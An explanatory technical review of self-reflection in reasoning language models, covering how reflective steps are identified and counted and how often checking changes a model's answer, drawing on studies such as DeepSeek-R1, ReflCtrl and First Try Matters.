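# Self-reflection in reasoning language models: when it improves answers and whether it tracks uncertainty

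## What is self-reflection in a reasoning model?

Self-reflection is when a language model re-examines, in its written reasoning, something it has already written. It occurs mostly in reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, in January 2025.

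A trace is the written reasoning for one attempt at one question. Most of a trace advances the solution, but a reflective step checks, doubts or revises earlier reasoning, and often opens with "Wait" or "Let me double-check". *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, used 23.2% of its reasoning for reflective steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 35.9% on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. These steps take computing time, so researchers want to know whether they improve answers and whether models reflect when they have grounds to be unsure.

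### From tokens to traces

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe this as a decision process whose state is the question plus everything written so far. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce many different traces, so researchers can compare attempts with and without reflection. Once "Wait" appears in a trace, it is part of the input for every later token, so it can change what follows even if it was drawn by chance.

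A stack of layers turns the input into next-token probabilities. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds to that vector twice. An attention block first adds information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block processes the result for that token alone. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Hidden states can carry information that never appears in the text. Researchers need the model's weights to read them, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

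Training begins with the prediction of ordinary text, which produces a base model. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers comes later. DeepSeek describes a pure case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025): a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded attempts whose final answer was right, and also rewarded the correct use of tags around the reasoning. Training then made above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less so, by an amount that depends on

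A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all have the same format score, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same value, so a "Wait" that contributes nothing to a correct attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. The reward includes no bonus or penalty for reflection. Training with this procedure raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a hard school competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

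Distillation is another way to train a reasoning model, and it takes less compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples that included reasoning from its larger models. A distilled model learns to imitate this reasoning token by token, including the phrases used for checking, but gets no reward for checks that work. Many experiments on reflection use these six models, so their results may partly describe imitation.

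### One trace, step by step

The appendix of *ReflCtrl* includes a complete trace of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B working on a GSM8K problem, which is to find how much Janet makes a day from selling eggs. Her ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest at $2 each. Blank lines divide the trace into eleven steps.

| Step | What the model writes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
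| 1 | Restates the problem | Forward |
| 2 | Lists the 16 eggs, the 3 eaten and the 4 baked | Forward |
| 3 | Opens with "Wait", then adds 3 + 4 = 7 | Forward |
| 4 | 16 − 7 = 9 eggs left | Forward |
| 5 | Notes the price of the 9 eggs | Forward |
| 6 | 9 × 2 = 18, so $18 a day | Forward; reaches an answer |
| 7 | "Wait, let me double-check my steps", then redoes the arithmetic | Reflective |
| 8 | Runs through the figures again and accepts them | Reflective |
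| 9 | Gives the quantities letters and adds 3 + 4 again | Reflective |
| 10 | Derives 9 and 18 again with the letters | Reflective |
| 11 | "Yes, that all checks out", and $18 once more | Reflective |

The $18 in step 6 is a candidate answer, meaning an answer that appears in the trace before the model commits to a final one. Every later step reviews work the model has already done. The word "Wait" is an unreliable sign of reflection, because in step 3 it introduces a sum the model had not yet done, and in steps 8 to 11 the model reflects without using it. Any method of counting reflective steps has to handle both cases.

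In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) call reflection confirmatory when it leaves the candidate answer unchanged. This was by far the more common outcome in the eight models they examined, and all five reflective steps in the duck trace are confirmatory. Reflection is corrective when it replaces a wrong candidate answer with the right one. If step 4 had miscounted the remaining eggs as 8 and step 6 had arrived at $16, a recount that ended in $18 would have been corrective.

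A reasoning shift, by contrast, occurs when the model abandons one strategy for a different one. The duck trace has no such shift. The letters in steps 9 and 10 stand for the same three sums, so they aren't a new method, even though they look like one.

### Reflection on request

Before reasoning models existed, researchers got a model to reflect by prompting it to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again. Several groups reported large gains. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of those gains to experimenters using the correct answers to decide when to stop. Right answers were therefore never revised, so the procedure could not lower accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, a prompt to continue also rules out an option, because it reveals that the previous choice was wrong.

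Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model's review of its own answers without the help of an answer key. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, self-correction with the key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7%, but one round of review without it lowered accuracy to 38.1%. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, also without the key, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The GPT-4 figures are based on 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to eight questions, but GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy, and rewording the request did not produce a gain. Huang and colleagues explain that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was right. They add that a request for review is itself a new prompt, which can lead a model to abandon a good answer.

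Newer work has weakened this result but not overturned it. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) reports modest gains from repeated review on one medical benchmark, MedQA, and little or negative effect on two others. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examines when a requested review helps, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. On questions that people had rated easy, review helped only when most, but not all, of the model's sampled answers were wrong. On hard questions, it did harm only when every sampled answer was already right. This is roughly what one would expect if the model is a weak judge of answers, since review would then help most when there are few correct answers to spoil.

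This does not settle the case of the duck trace, where nobody asked for a review. Spontaneous reflection comes from the model's own next-token probabilities, and reinforcement learning may have shaped it. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested spontaneous and prompted reflection on the same small Qwen and Llama models. Spontaneous reasoning shifts generally did not raise accuracy, but a second attempt with an added instruction to reconsider did, so evidence about one kind should not be applied to the other without a test.

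### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero shifted interest to spontaneous reflection. DeepSeek published a trace from the middle of its training in which the model works through several lines of an equation with nested square roots, breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. Over the training run, the count of ten reflective words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the right incentives were enough for a model to develop reflection by itself, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still gives much the same account.

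The counts are weaker evidence than they look. The ten words include "but" and "however", which have many other uses. Responses also grew much longer during training, so part of the rise may just reflect more text. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length. Response length then jumped, close to the point where the use of "wait" began to rise sharply.

Some base models produce self-reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, and found "Aha", "wait" and calls to verify the problem in its responses. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports the same of a far smaller pretrained Qwen model, though at a low rate. DeepSeek-V3-Base probably learned these phrases from its pretraining data, which DeepSeek says included some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's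 models.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that began from base models without the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of them "wait" stayed below one occurrence per 20,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on traces introduced the word in 13 of 14 models whose base lacked it. Reinforcement learning could make the word more common where it already existed. In OLMo-3, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from about 5 to about 13 per thousand tokens. Reasoning can therefore improve greatly without the word, and a rise in its frequency does not show that reinforcement learning invented the behaviour. The study counts a word, but a model can check its work without writing "wait". It also covers models of up to 32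 billion parameters and did not retrace R1-Zero's own training.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro propose a stricter test for an "aha moment". Earlier versions of the model must fail on the problem and rarely shift strategy on it, and at the version in question, traces with a shift must succeed more often than traces overall. Events that met all three conditions were vanishingly rare in their training runs. Those runs were a modest trial of the idea, since the models had at most 8 billion parameters and the main one improved only from 31% to 35% on mathematics.

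### What "adds value" can mean

People who disagree about whether reflection is useful are often measuring different things. The narrowest measure is correction, which is how often reflection turns a wrong candidate answer into the right one. A single trace can show that this happens, but it leaves out the cases where reflection turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Net gain counts both. For a set of questions,

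net gain = share turned from wrong to right − share turned from right to wrong.

Suppose a model's first candidate answer is right on 70 questions out of 100, and reflection then corrects six wrong answers and spoils four right ones. Accuracy rises to 72%, a net gain of only two points despite six corrections. Kang and colleagues measure net gain by comparing the accuracy of the first candidate answer with that of the final one. Net gain can be negative even when a model corrects some of its answers, as happened with GPT-3.5 in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

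Reflection has training value if it helps another model that learns from the traces. A check that doesn't help the model that wrote it might still make the trace a better training example, perhaps because it shows a second way to solve the problem. Reflection could therefore be worth keeping in training data even if it barely helps a model answer. An experiment that deletes reflective steps while a model is answering cannot detect this benefit.

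### What "tracks uncertainty" can mean

The claim that models reflect when they are unsure is also ambiguous. In its loosest form, it means that harder questions get more reflection, but whether this holds depends on how reflection is counted. Yan and colleagues found a larger reflective share on the harder MATH-500 than on GSM8K, which fits the claim. Kang and colleagues, who count only what follows the first candidate answer, found more reflection on easier benchmarks, because on hard ones the models took longer to reach a first answer.

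A tighter claim concerns moments within a trace: reflection tends to begin where the next-token probabilities are spread out. The usual measure of spread is token entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p(v) is its probability of coming next. Take two invented points in the duck trace. After "9 times 2 is", let "18" have probability 0.99 and "16" have 0.01. The entropy is −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01), or about 0.06. At the start of the next step, let "Wait", "So", "Now" and "Then" have 0.25 each. The entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the quantity for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "thus" were among the highest.

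The second invented point also shows the trouble with this measure. All four candidates are connecting words, and the model could be certain of $18 whichever one the draw selects. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the parts exactly. If s is the total probability of connectives and formatting tokens, then

H = H(s) + s · H(which connective) + (1 − s) · H(which content),

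where H(s) is the entropy of the choice between connective and content. Only the last term concerns content such as "12" or "7". In mathematics-trained and distilled models, the connective side accounted for 26 to 41% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy. Content words bring noise of their own: *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a near-even choice between "company" and "company's", and *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that fewer than a tenth of high-entropy tokens serve to plan the reasoning. High entropy just before a reflective step is therefore compatible with doubt about the answer, but also with an open choice of phrasing.

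The strongest claim is that an internal signal of doubt causes the model to reflect. A correlation cannot establish this, because a hard question may raise entropy and reflection separately, and a distilled model may write "Wait" after a result because its training traces did. Researchers have to intervene, as Kou and colleagues did by giving OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, either intact or with one planted arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the faulty cases and 25.4% of the intact ones, compared with 47.1% and 19.9% for the base model. The word does respond to errors, but it also appears after a quarter of sound openings, and how reliably it indicates an error changes with training. Because the test changed only the text, it cannot show whether a state of doubt in the model's hidden states produces the effect.

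## How are reflective steps identified and counted?

To measure how often models reflect, researchers need a rule for identifying the reflective parts of a trace. Reading hundreds of thousands of steps by hand is impractical, so they automate the rule, mostly in one of four ways: searching for keywords, asking a second language model to label each step, extracting the successive candidate answers, or asking a second model whether the strategy changed. These methods pick out different text, which explains some of the disagreement between studies.

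### Keywords

The easiest method is to search for certain phrases. Yan and colleagues count a step as reflective if it contains "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". *From Emergence to Control* counts a whole response as reflective if it contains any word or phrase on a keyword list. "Wait" made up about 97.2% of the matches, so in practice this measure mostly detects that word.

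Yan and colleagues checked their list against the language model Qwen3-32B, which served as a judge. They used both to label the same 28,413 steps, from 1,000 traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B generated on GSM8K.

| | Judge: reflective | Judge: not reflective |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword present | 2,899 | 1,577 |
| No keyword | 2,018 | 21,919 |

The two methods agreed on 87.3% of steps, but the judge called only 17.3% of steps reflective, so labeling every step "not reflective" would have matched the judge 82.7% of the time. Precision and recall leave out the many steps that neither method called reflective (the bottom-right cell). Precision is the share of steps flagged by the keyword method that the judge also called reflective, which was 2,899 out of 4,476, or 64.8%. Recall is the share of the judge's reflective steps that the keyword method also flagged, which was 2,899 out of 4,917,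 or 59.0%.

Cohen's kappa is a single number that corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For this table, two labellers who assigned labels at random, each keeping to its own overall rate, would be expected to agree 72.4% of the time. Correcting the observed agreement for chance gives a kappa of about 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

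Some of the apparent errors arise because the judge was told to mark only the step where a reflection starts. A second "wait" within the same check therefore counted as a false positive, so the 64.8% probably understates how often a keyword appears in reflective text. The same instruction inflates recall, because missing the later steps of a check doesn't count as an error. In the duck trace, the keyword list flags steps 3 and 7. Step 7 is the only start of a reflection, so recall is perfect by the judge's standard, even though the list finds only one of the five reflective steps.

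The keywords also missed the start of some reflective steps, such as "Hold on, is that right?" and checks that begin without a verbal signal. These errors matter most when counting steps. When Yan and colleagues averaged hidden states over many steps, the keywords and the judge's labels gave similar results.

### A judge for each step

A language model can identify reflective steps such as "Hold on, is that right?" without a list of phrases, but what it counts depends on its prompt. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, gave GPT-5 a strict prompt. A step is reflective only if the model that wrote it explicitly refers to its own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises that reasoning. The prompt counts "I should check" as reflective but always excludes calculation, algebra and explanation.

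The prompt presents one step at a time, so the judge cannot detect that a calculation repeats an earlier one. It would classify steps 9 and 10 of the duck trace, which redo the sums with letters, as ordinary algebra. On the other hand, the prompt includes proposals to change approach, which a narrower definition of checking would exclude. It also counts every qualifying step, whereas Yan and colleagues' judge counted only the first step of each reflection.

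By this rule, reflective steps often made up nearly a third or more of all steps across four models and four mathematics benchmarks. That is more than Yan and colleagues found using keywords on GSM8K, although a strict rule would be expected to give a low count. The models and problems also differ, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the rule.

Long and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort reflective steps into "rechecks" of earlier results and "rethinks" of the strategy. A human expert sorted 1,000 of the steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. This agreement supports the sorting, but GPT-5 had already classed all 1,000 steps as reflective, so the test doesn't measure how often it mistakes an ordinary step for reflection or overlooks a reflective one.

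In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to find reflections that merely affirm what came before in traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its accuracy was 80.6% against hand labels for the responses to 20 problems. It had difficulty with affirmations that only repeat an earlier conclusion, without a signal such as "that's correct". So a model used as a judge can also depend on marker words, though less rigidly than a keyword search.

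Trace length is another difficulty. *ConCISE* (2025) gives a judge, Qwen-Max, the whole trace and asks it to group the steps that belong to the same reflection. The paper describes the judge as reliable on traces of moderate length, but this does not show that it is reliable on competition problems, where traces can exceed ten thousand tokens.

### Successive candidate answers

Kang and colleagues identify reflections by where candidate answers appear in a trace rather than by wording. They give gpt-oss-120b the problem and a line-numbered trace, and ask it for every line that states an answer. A line also counts if it is one trivial operation away from an answer, as when it gives N and the problem asks for the last three digits of N. The model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem to do this. They count the text between one candidate answer and the next as one reflection.

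This method catches silent rechecking after an answer, such as steps 8 to 11 of the duck trace. It also records the answer before and after each reflection, so researchers can see whether it changed. Its main weakness is that it misses checks made before the first candidate answer, and that answer tends to come late on hard problems. *ConCISE* includes these early checks because its judge locates the first answer and it counts reflections before and after that point separately.

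The extractor can also overcount. It is prompted to extract every restatement of an answer, so if a model writes "so the answer is 18" and then puts 18 in a box, the extractor counts two candidates and, by definition, a reflection between them.

Four people checked 426 extracted candidates from 100 traces. They accepted 94.1% of the lines as containing a candidate answer, and 94.0% of the answers as having the right form. They saw only lines that the extractor had picked, so these figures measure precision, and the number of missed candidates is unknown. Missing the first candidate matters most, because everything before the first detected candidate counts as forward reasoning. Kang and colleagues tried two extractor models with two prompts each, and all four versions placed the first candidate at similar points in the traces. This makes an erratic extractor unlikely, although all four could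 miss the same candidates.

### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro look for reasoning shifts, which are much rarer than checks. A program first searches the trace for a cue from a long list that runs from "wait" and "hold on" to "off-by-one" and "dead end". If it finds none, the trace gets the label "no shift". Otherwise GPT-4o reads up to 4,096 characters of the reasoning and decides whether the model also made a material revision, such as rejecting an earlier idea or switching method. Uncertain verdicts count as "no shift" too. The method therefore ignores routine checks by design, and it misses any shift that the model makes without a cue.

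In a sample of only 20 traces, GPT-4o's labels matched the majority vote of human annotators on 18, for a kappa of 0.79. The annotators agreed with one another much less (average kappa 0.42), and GPT-4o's average kappa against individual annotators was 0.51. People evidently find it hard to say what counts as a change of strategy. The annotators also used a narrower definition than GPT-4o. Their instructions excluded small arithmetic fixes, while GPT-4o's prompt allowed a new candidate answer or a repaired contradiction to count.

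Five wordings of the judge's prompt gave the same label on 98 to 99% of MATH-500 traces, but the kappas were between 0.66 and 0.77 because, as with the keywords, almost every trace is a "no".

To test the cue search, people read 100 responses without cue words, all from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, and found no shifts. The sample is small for such a rare event, since the full method found shifts in 2.65% of this model's mathematics traces. If shifts were equally common in responses without cues, there would still be about a 1 in 15 chance of finding none in 100 responses.

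### One invented trace, four counts

In the following invented trace, the question is how much two adults and three children pay for a train journey if an adult ticket costs $12 and children travel at half price. The labels come from applying each method's written rules by hand, using Yan and colleagues' keywords and Long and colleagues' strict prompt.

| Step | What the model writes | Keywords | Strict step judge | Candidate answers | Strategy judge |
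|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wait, so a child pays half of $12, which is $6." | Reflective | No | No | No |
| 2 | "Two adults pay $24 and three children pay $18, so $42." | No | No | First candidate | No |
| 3 | "Hold on, is that right? I may have mixed up the two groups." | No | Reflective | Reflection | No |
| 4 | "2 × 12 = 24, 3 × 6 = 18, and 24 + 18 = 42." | No | No | Reflection; second candidate | No |
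| 5 | "So they pay $42." | No | No | Reflection; third candidate | No |
| Count | | 1 step in 5 | 1 step in 5 | 2 reflections over 3 steps | No shift |

The keyword method and the strict judge both label 20% of steps as reflective, but they have no steps in common, so matching rates are not evidence that the labels match. Steps 3 and 4 are the ones that are actually reflective, and no method labels exactly those two. As in the duck trace, a step can contain a marker word without being reflective (step 1) or be reflective without containing one (step 4).

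Small edits to the trace would change the counts. If step 3 opened with "Wait" instead of "Hold on", the keyword count would double. Suppose instead that step 2 had said $48 and step 4 had corrected it to $42. Under its instructions, GPT-4o could report a shift because the candidate answer changed, but the human annotators, under theirs, would dismiss the change as a small arithmetic fix.

### Rates and their denominators

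Responses can also be classified by whether they contain any self-correction. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the full response, and asked it whether the model had revised or corrected a previous step or claim. They covered 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, some with images. GPT-4o's labels for self-correction had kappas of 0.53 to 0.82 against three other judge models. A manual check of 120 traces found 95.1% agreement, but that figure pools six behaviours, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o identifies self-correction.

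| Study | What it counts | Rate | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Steps with a keyword, three distilled Qwen models on GSM8K | 19.6–23.4% | All steps |
| Long and colleagues | Steps that explicitly monitor or revise the reasoning, four models on competition mathematics | Often about a third or more | All steps |
| Kang and colleagues | Candidate answers, eight models on five mathematics benchmarks | 2.5–9.3 on average | Per trace |
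| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Traces with a change of strategy, on mathematics, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles | 6.31% | All traces |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | Responses with a self-correction, reasoning models on six benchmarks | About 21–55% | All responses |

The last two rates use the same denominator and judge model, but differ at least threefold. This is partly because their definitions differ, since a corrected sum counts as self-correction but isn't necessarily a change of strategy. The task also matters. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results, the rate for the smallest model ranged from 1.22% on crosswords to 14.32% on the sliding-block puzzles.

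Length also affects any rate per response, since a longer response has more chances to contain at least one event. If each step independently has a 2% chance of correcting an earlier one, a 10-step response has an 18% chance of containing a correction, and a 40-step response has a 55% chance. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro capped their mathematics responses at 750 tokens, which would lower their rate. Nyandwi and colleagues found that only 3 to 15% of responses from comparison models without reasoning training contained a self-correction. Reasoning models write longer responses, so some of the difference between them and the comparison models may come from length alone.

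Rates can vary even within one study. When Yan and colleagues compared their keyword list with the judge, the keywords flagged 15.8% of steps. In their analysis of token entropy, which used the same model and benchmark, 32.9% of consecutive pairs of steps ended in a reflective step. Counting pairs excludes only the first step of each trace, which cannot double the rate, so the two analyses probably used different traces or labelled them differently.

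## How often does a check change the answer?

Once a reasoning model has written an answer, further checking rarely changes it. Kang and colleagues made the most complete count of these changes by comparing each candidate answer in a trace with the one before it.

### Five kinds of transition

The traces come from eight open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four learned to reason through reinforcement learning (MiMo-7B-RL, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral-Small-2506 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1), and Kang and colleagues class the other four as distilled. Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, and four at each of 83 problems from AMC, an easier school competition. It made one attempt at each of 675 problems from Olympiad Bench and 500 from MATH-500. This produced 3,427 traces per model, 56% of them on AIME problems.

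A rule-based program marked each candidate answer right or wrong. The step from one candidate to the next is a transition, and there are five types. In the examples below, the right answer is 18.

| Transition | Example | Kang and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 18, then 18 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 16, then 16 | Confirmatory |
| Wrong to right | 16, then 18 | Corrective |
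| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 16, then 20 | Neither |
| Right to wrong | 18, then 16 | Neither |

More than 90% of transitions from one answer to the next were confirmatory, meaning the answer stayed the same. Corrective transitions, from a wrong answer to a right one, mostly made up less than 2%. The confirmatory share includes errors that the check missed as well as right answers that needed no correction. It also includes cases where the model only restated its answer.

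The table below shows the net gain in accuracy from the first candidate to the final answer, averaged over the five benchmarks. The last column shows the average number of tokens after the first candidate divided by the average total.

| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Net gain, points | Tokens after first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 2.4 | 20% |
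| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 2.9 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3.5 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 1.6 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3.1 | 21% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 3.0 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 1.5 | 30% |

Kang and colleagues report a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points and a token share of 16.8 to 47.8% in their main text. Their appendix gives the same gains, apart from rounding, but the share calculated from its token counts is lower, at 15 to 41%. With either range, the models spent a substantial part of their reasoning on a small improvement.

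The improvement also varied by benchmark. Averaged over the eight models, it was 6.0 points on Olympiad Bench and 3.8 on MATH-500, but only 2.1 on AIME 2025 and 0.6 on both AIME 2024 and AMC. In three of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell after the first candidate. The largest fall was for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B on AMC, from 92.8% to 90.7%. Some of the gain on Olympiad Bench and MATH-500 may come from notation. Answers on these benchmarks can be formulas, so the program might reject a first candidate in an unfinished form and accept the same answer after the model rewrites it. This is less likely on AIME, where answers are whole numbers.

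### How rare corrections add several points

A corrective share below 2% can still produce a gain of three points, because the share is measured over transitions and the gain over traces. A trace can contain many transitions but needs only one correction to end up right.

Suppose a model writes 100 traces with five candidate answers each, which gives 400 transitions from one answer to the next. If six of these, each in a different trace, go from wrong to right, they are only 1.5% of transitions but correct the answer in 6% of traces. If two other traces go from right to wrong, accuracy rises by four points between the first answer and the last.

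In general, a trace gains or loses a right answer only at these two types of transition. If the last candidate is also the final answer, then

net gain = transitions per trace × (corrective share − right-to-wrong share).

In the example, this is 4 × (1.5% − 0.5%) = 4 points. The formula also covers traces that change more than once. A trace that goes from right to wrong and back contains one loss and one correction, which cancel out.

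For Qwen3-8B, the appendix figures imply about four transitions per trace and a net gain of about 3.3 points when all traces are pooled. Wrong-to-right transitions therefore outnumbered right-to-wrong ones by only about 0.8% of all transitions.

The gain looks larger as a share of initial errors. Qwen3-8B's first candidate answer was wrong in 18.8% of cases, so a net gain of 3.5 points reduced its errors by almost a fifth. Across the eight models, the reduction ranged from 7% to 19%. Most checks change nothing, partly because most first answers are already right, but most wrong answers are also left unchanged.

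### Confirmation in other studies

Long and colleagues studied rechecks of any earlier result, including intermediate ones. GPT-5 read each reflective step in context and labelled a recheck corrective only if it identified a real error in the earlier result and corrected it. All other rechecks counted as confirmatory, even those that missed a real error or introduced a new one. About 85 to 95% of the rechecks in Qwen3-8B's traces on four mathematics benchmarks were confirmatory. QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed a similar imbalance.

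A human expert labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps and found 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones, so about 11% of the rechecks were corrective. GPT-5 also labelled 47 of those 54 as corrective, so the step-level result does not seem to depend on a quirk of the judge.

The rate may depend on how much text is judged at once, however. To build a tool for suppressing needless checks, Long and colleagues also collected about 10,000 rechecks from traces on older competition problems. GPT-5 labelled roughly 30% of these as necessary, meaning that they identified an error or corrected a result. This time it judged a passage around the start of each check instead of a single step, so it could count a check as necessary even if the error appeared a few lines later. It also discarded unclear cases, and the problems were different, so the gap has several possible causes. Even at 30%,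 most checks would only confirm earlier work, but a substantial minority would find or correct an error.

In their study of self-affirmation reflections, Liu and colleagues compared the opening words of affirming and other reflections in solutions to 500 problems from the MATH training set. They did not report how common each type was, so there is no confirmation rate to compare with the other two.

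Liu and colleagues found that some traces ended in a loop, with the model repeatedly confirming the same result. They removed these endings because the repetition distorted the statistics. A single looping trace could add as many confirmations to a count of transitions as dozens of ordinary traces.

An affirmation can also be mistaken. In one of their examples, the task is to count the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. The answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. In the trace, the model calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and then writes "Yes, that's correct". The multiplication is right, but most of the six positions it counts for the mathematics books would split the English books.

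### Corrections before the first answer

The main objection to Kang and colleagues' result is that they start counting at the first candidate answer, so any corrections the model makes while deriving that answer count as part of the first try. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first candidate and 3,705 after it, so the analysis of reflection excluded 77% of the reasoning.

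In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found many checks in this earlier part. There were 19.1 checks of recent steps per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of the final answer. The researchers split traces from QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b into steps of about a sentence and had Gemini models link each step to the earlier steps it used, checked or contradicted. The tasks were AIME 2024, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and debating topics.

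Lee and colleagues then examined cases where the model explicitly corrected a step. The original step was right 64% of the time and its replacement 84% of the time. Replacements contributed to a correct final answer in 20% of cases, compared with 5% for the originals. Models therefore do make useful corrections before they reach an answer.

These figures don't show how often that happens, because they cover only checks that led to an explicit correction. If the automatic labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the "corrected" steps had nothing wrong with them. But the labels are imperfect, and the automatic links between steps had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.65 out of 1 against human annotations.

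Long and colleagues' rechecks include checks of intermediate results, and most of those also confirmed the earlier result, so correction isn't common even if the objection holds. But the objection does limit what we can conclude from Kang and colleagues' finding that models rarely change an answer after writing it down. That finding doesn't show that models rarely correct themselves, or that their first answers would be as good without the earlier checks.

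### Right answers that get lost

A small net gain can hide a larger number of wrong answers corrected and right answers lost. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, argue that losses outnumber corrections. They compared the first full solution in a trace with later ones, using five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. Leaving aside cases where both were right, later solutions turned a right answer into a wrong one in 13 to 21% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 1 to 7%.

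This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, which both groups tested. Jiang and colleagues' shares for that case are 15.5% losses and 5.4% repairs. If about 29% of traces end with a wrong answer, as in Kang and colleagues' data, those shares give roughly five losses and two repairs per 100 traces. Accuracy would then fall by about three points, but Kang and colleagues measured a rise of 2.9. The results may differ because a later solution can be wrong without becoming the model's final answer. Kang and colleagues' figures are a better guide to net gain because they compare the first candidate directly with the submitted answer.

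Other researchers cut a trace short and make the model answer immediately. This method, called forced answering, can reveal an answer that the model has not yet written down. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses it on five reasoning models and five benchmarks to find the earliest step at which the forced answer matches the final one. Between 41% and 52% of tokens came after that step. This share is higher than in Kang and colleagues' data, perhaps because models can often give their final answer before they first state it in the trace, although the models and tasks also differ.

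In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made models give an answer after every line of reasoning. The text-only models Qwen3 and InternS1 gave a right answer at some earlier point but a wrong one at the end on 20 to 33% of questions from GPQA and AIME 2025. This method tends to overstate losses, because Qwen3 averaged 372 lines on AIME 2025 and so had hundreds of chances to produce the right answer once, and some right answers on multiple-choice GPQA would be lucky guesses.

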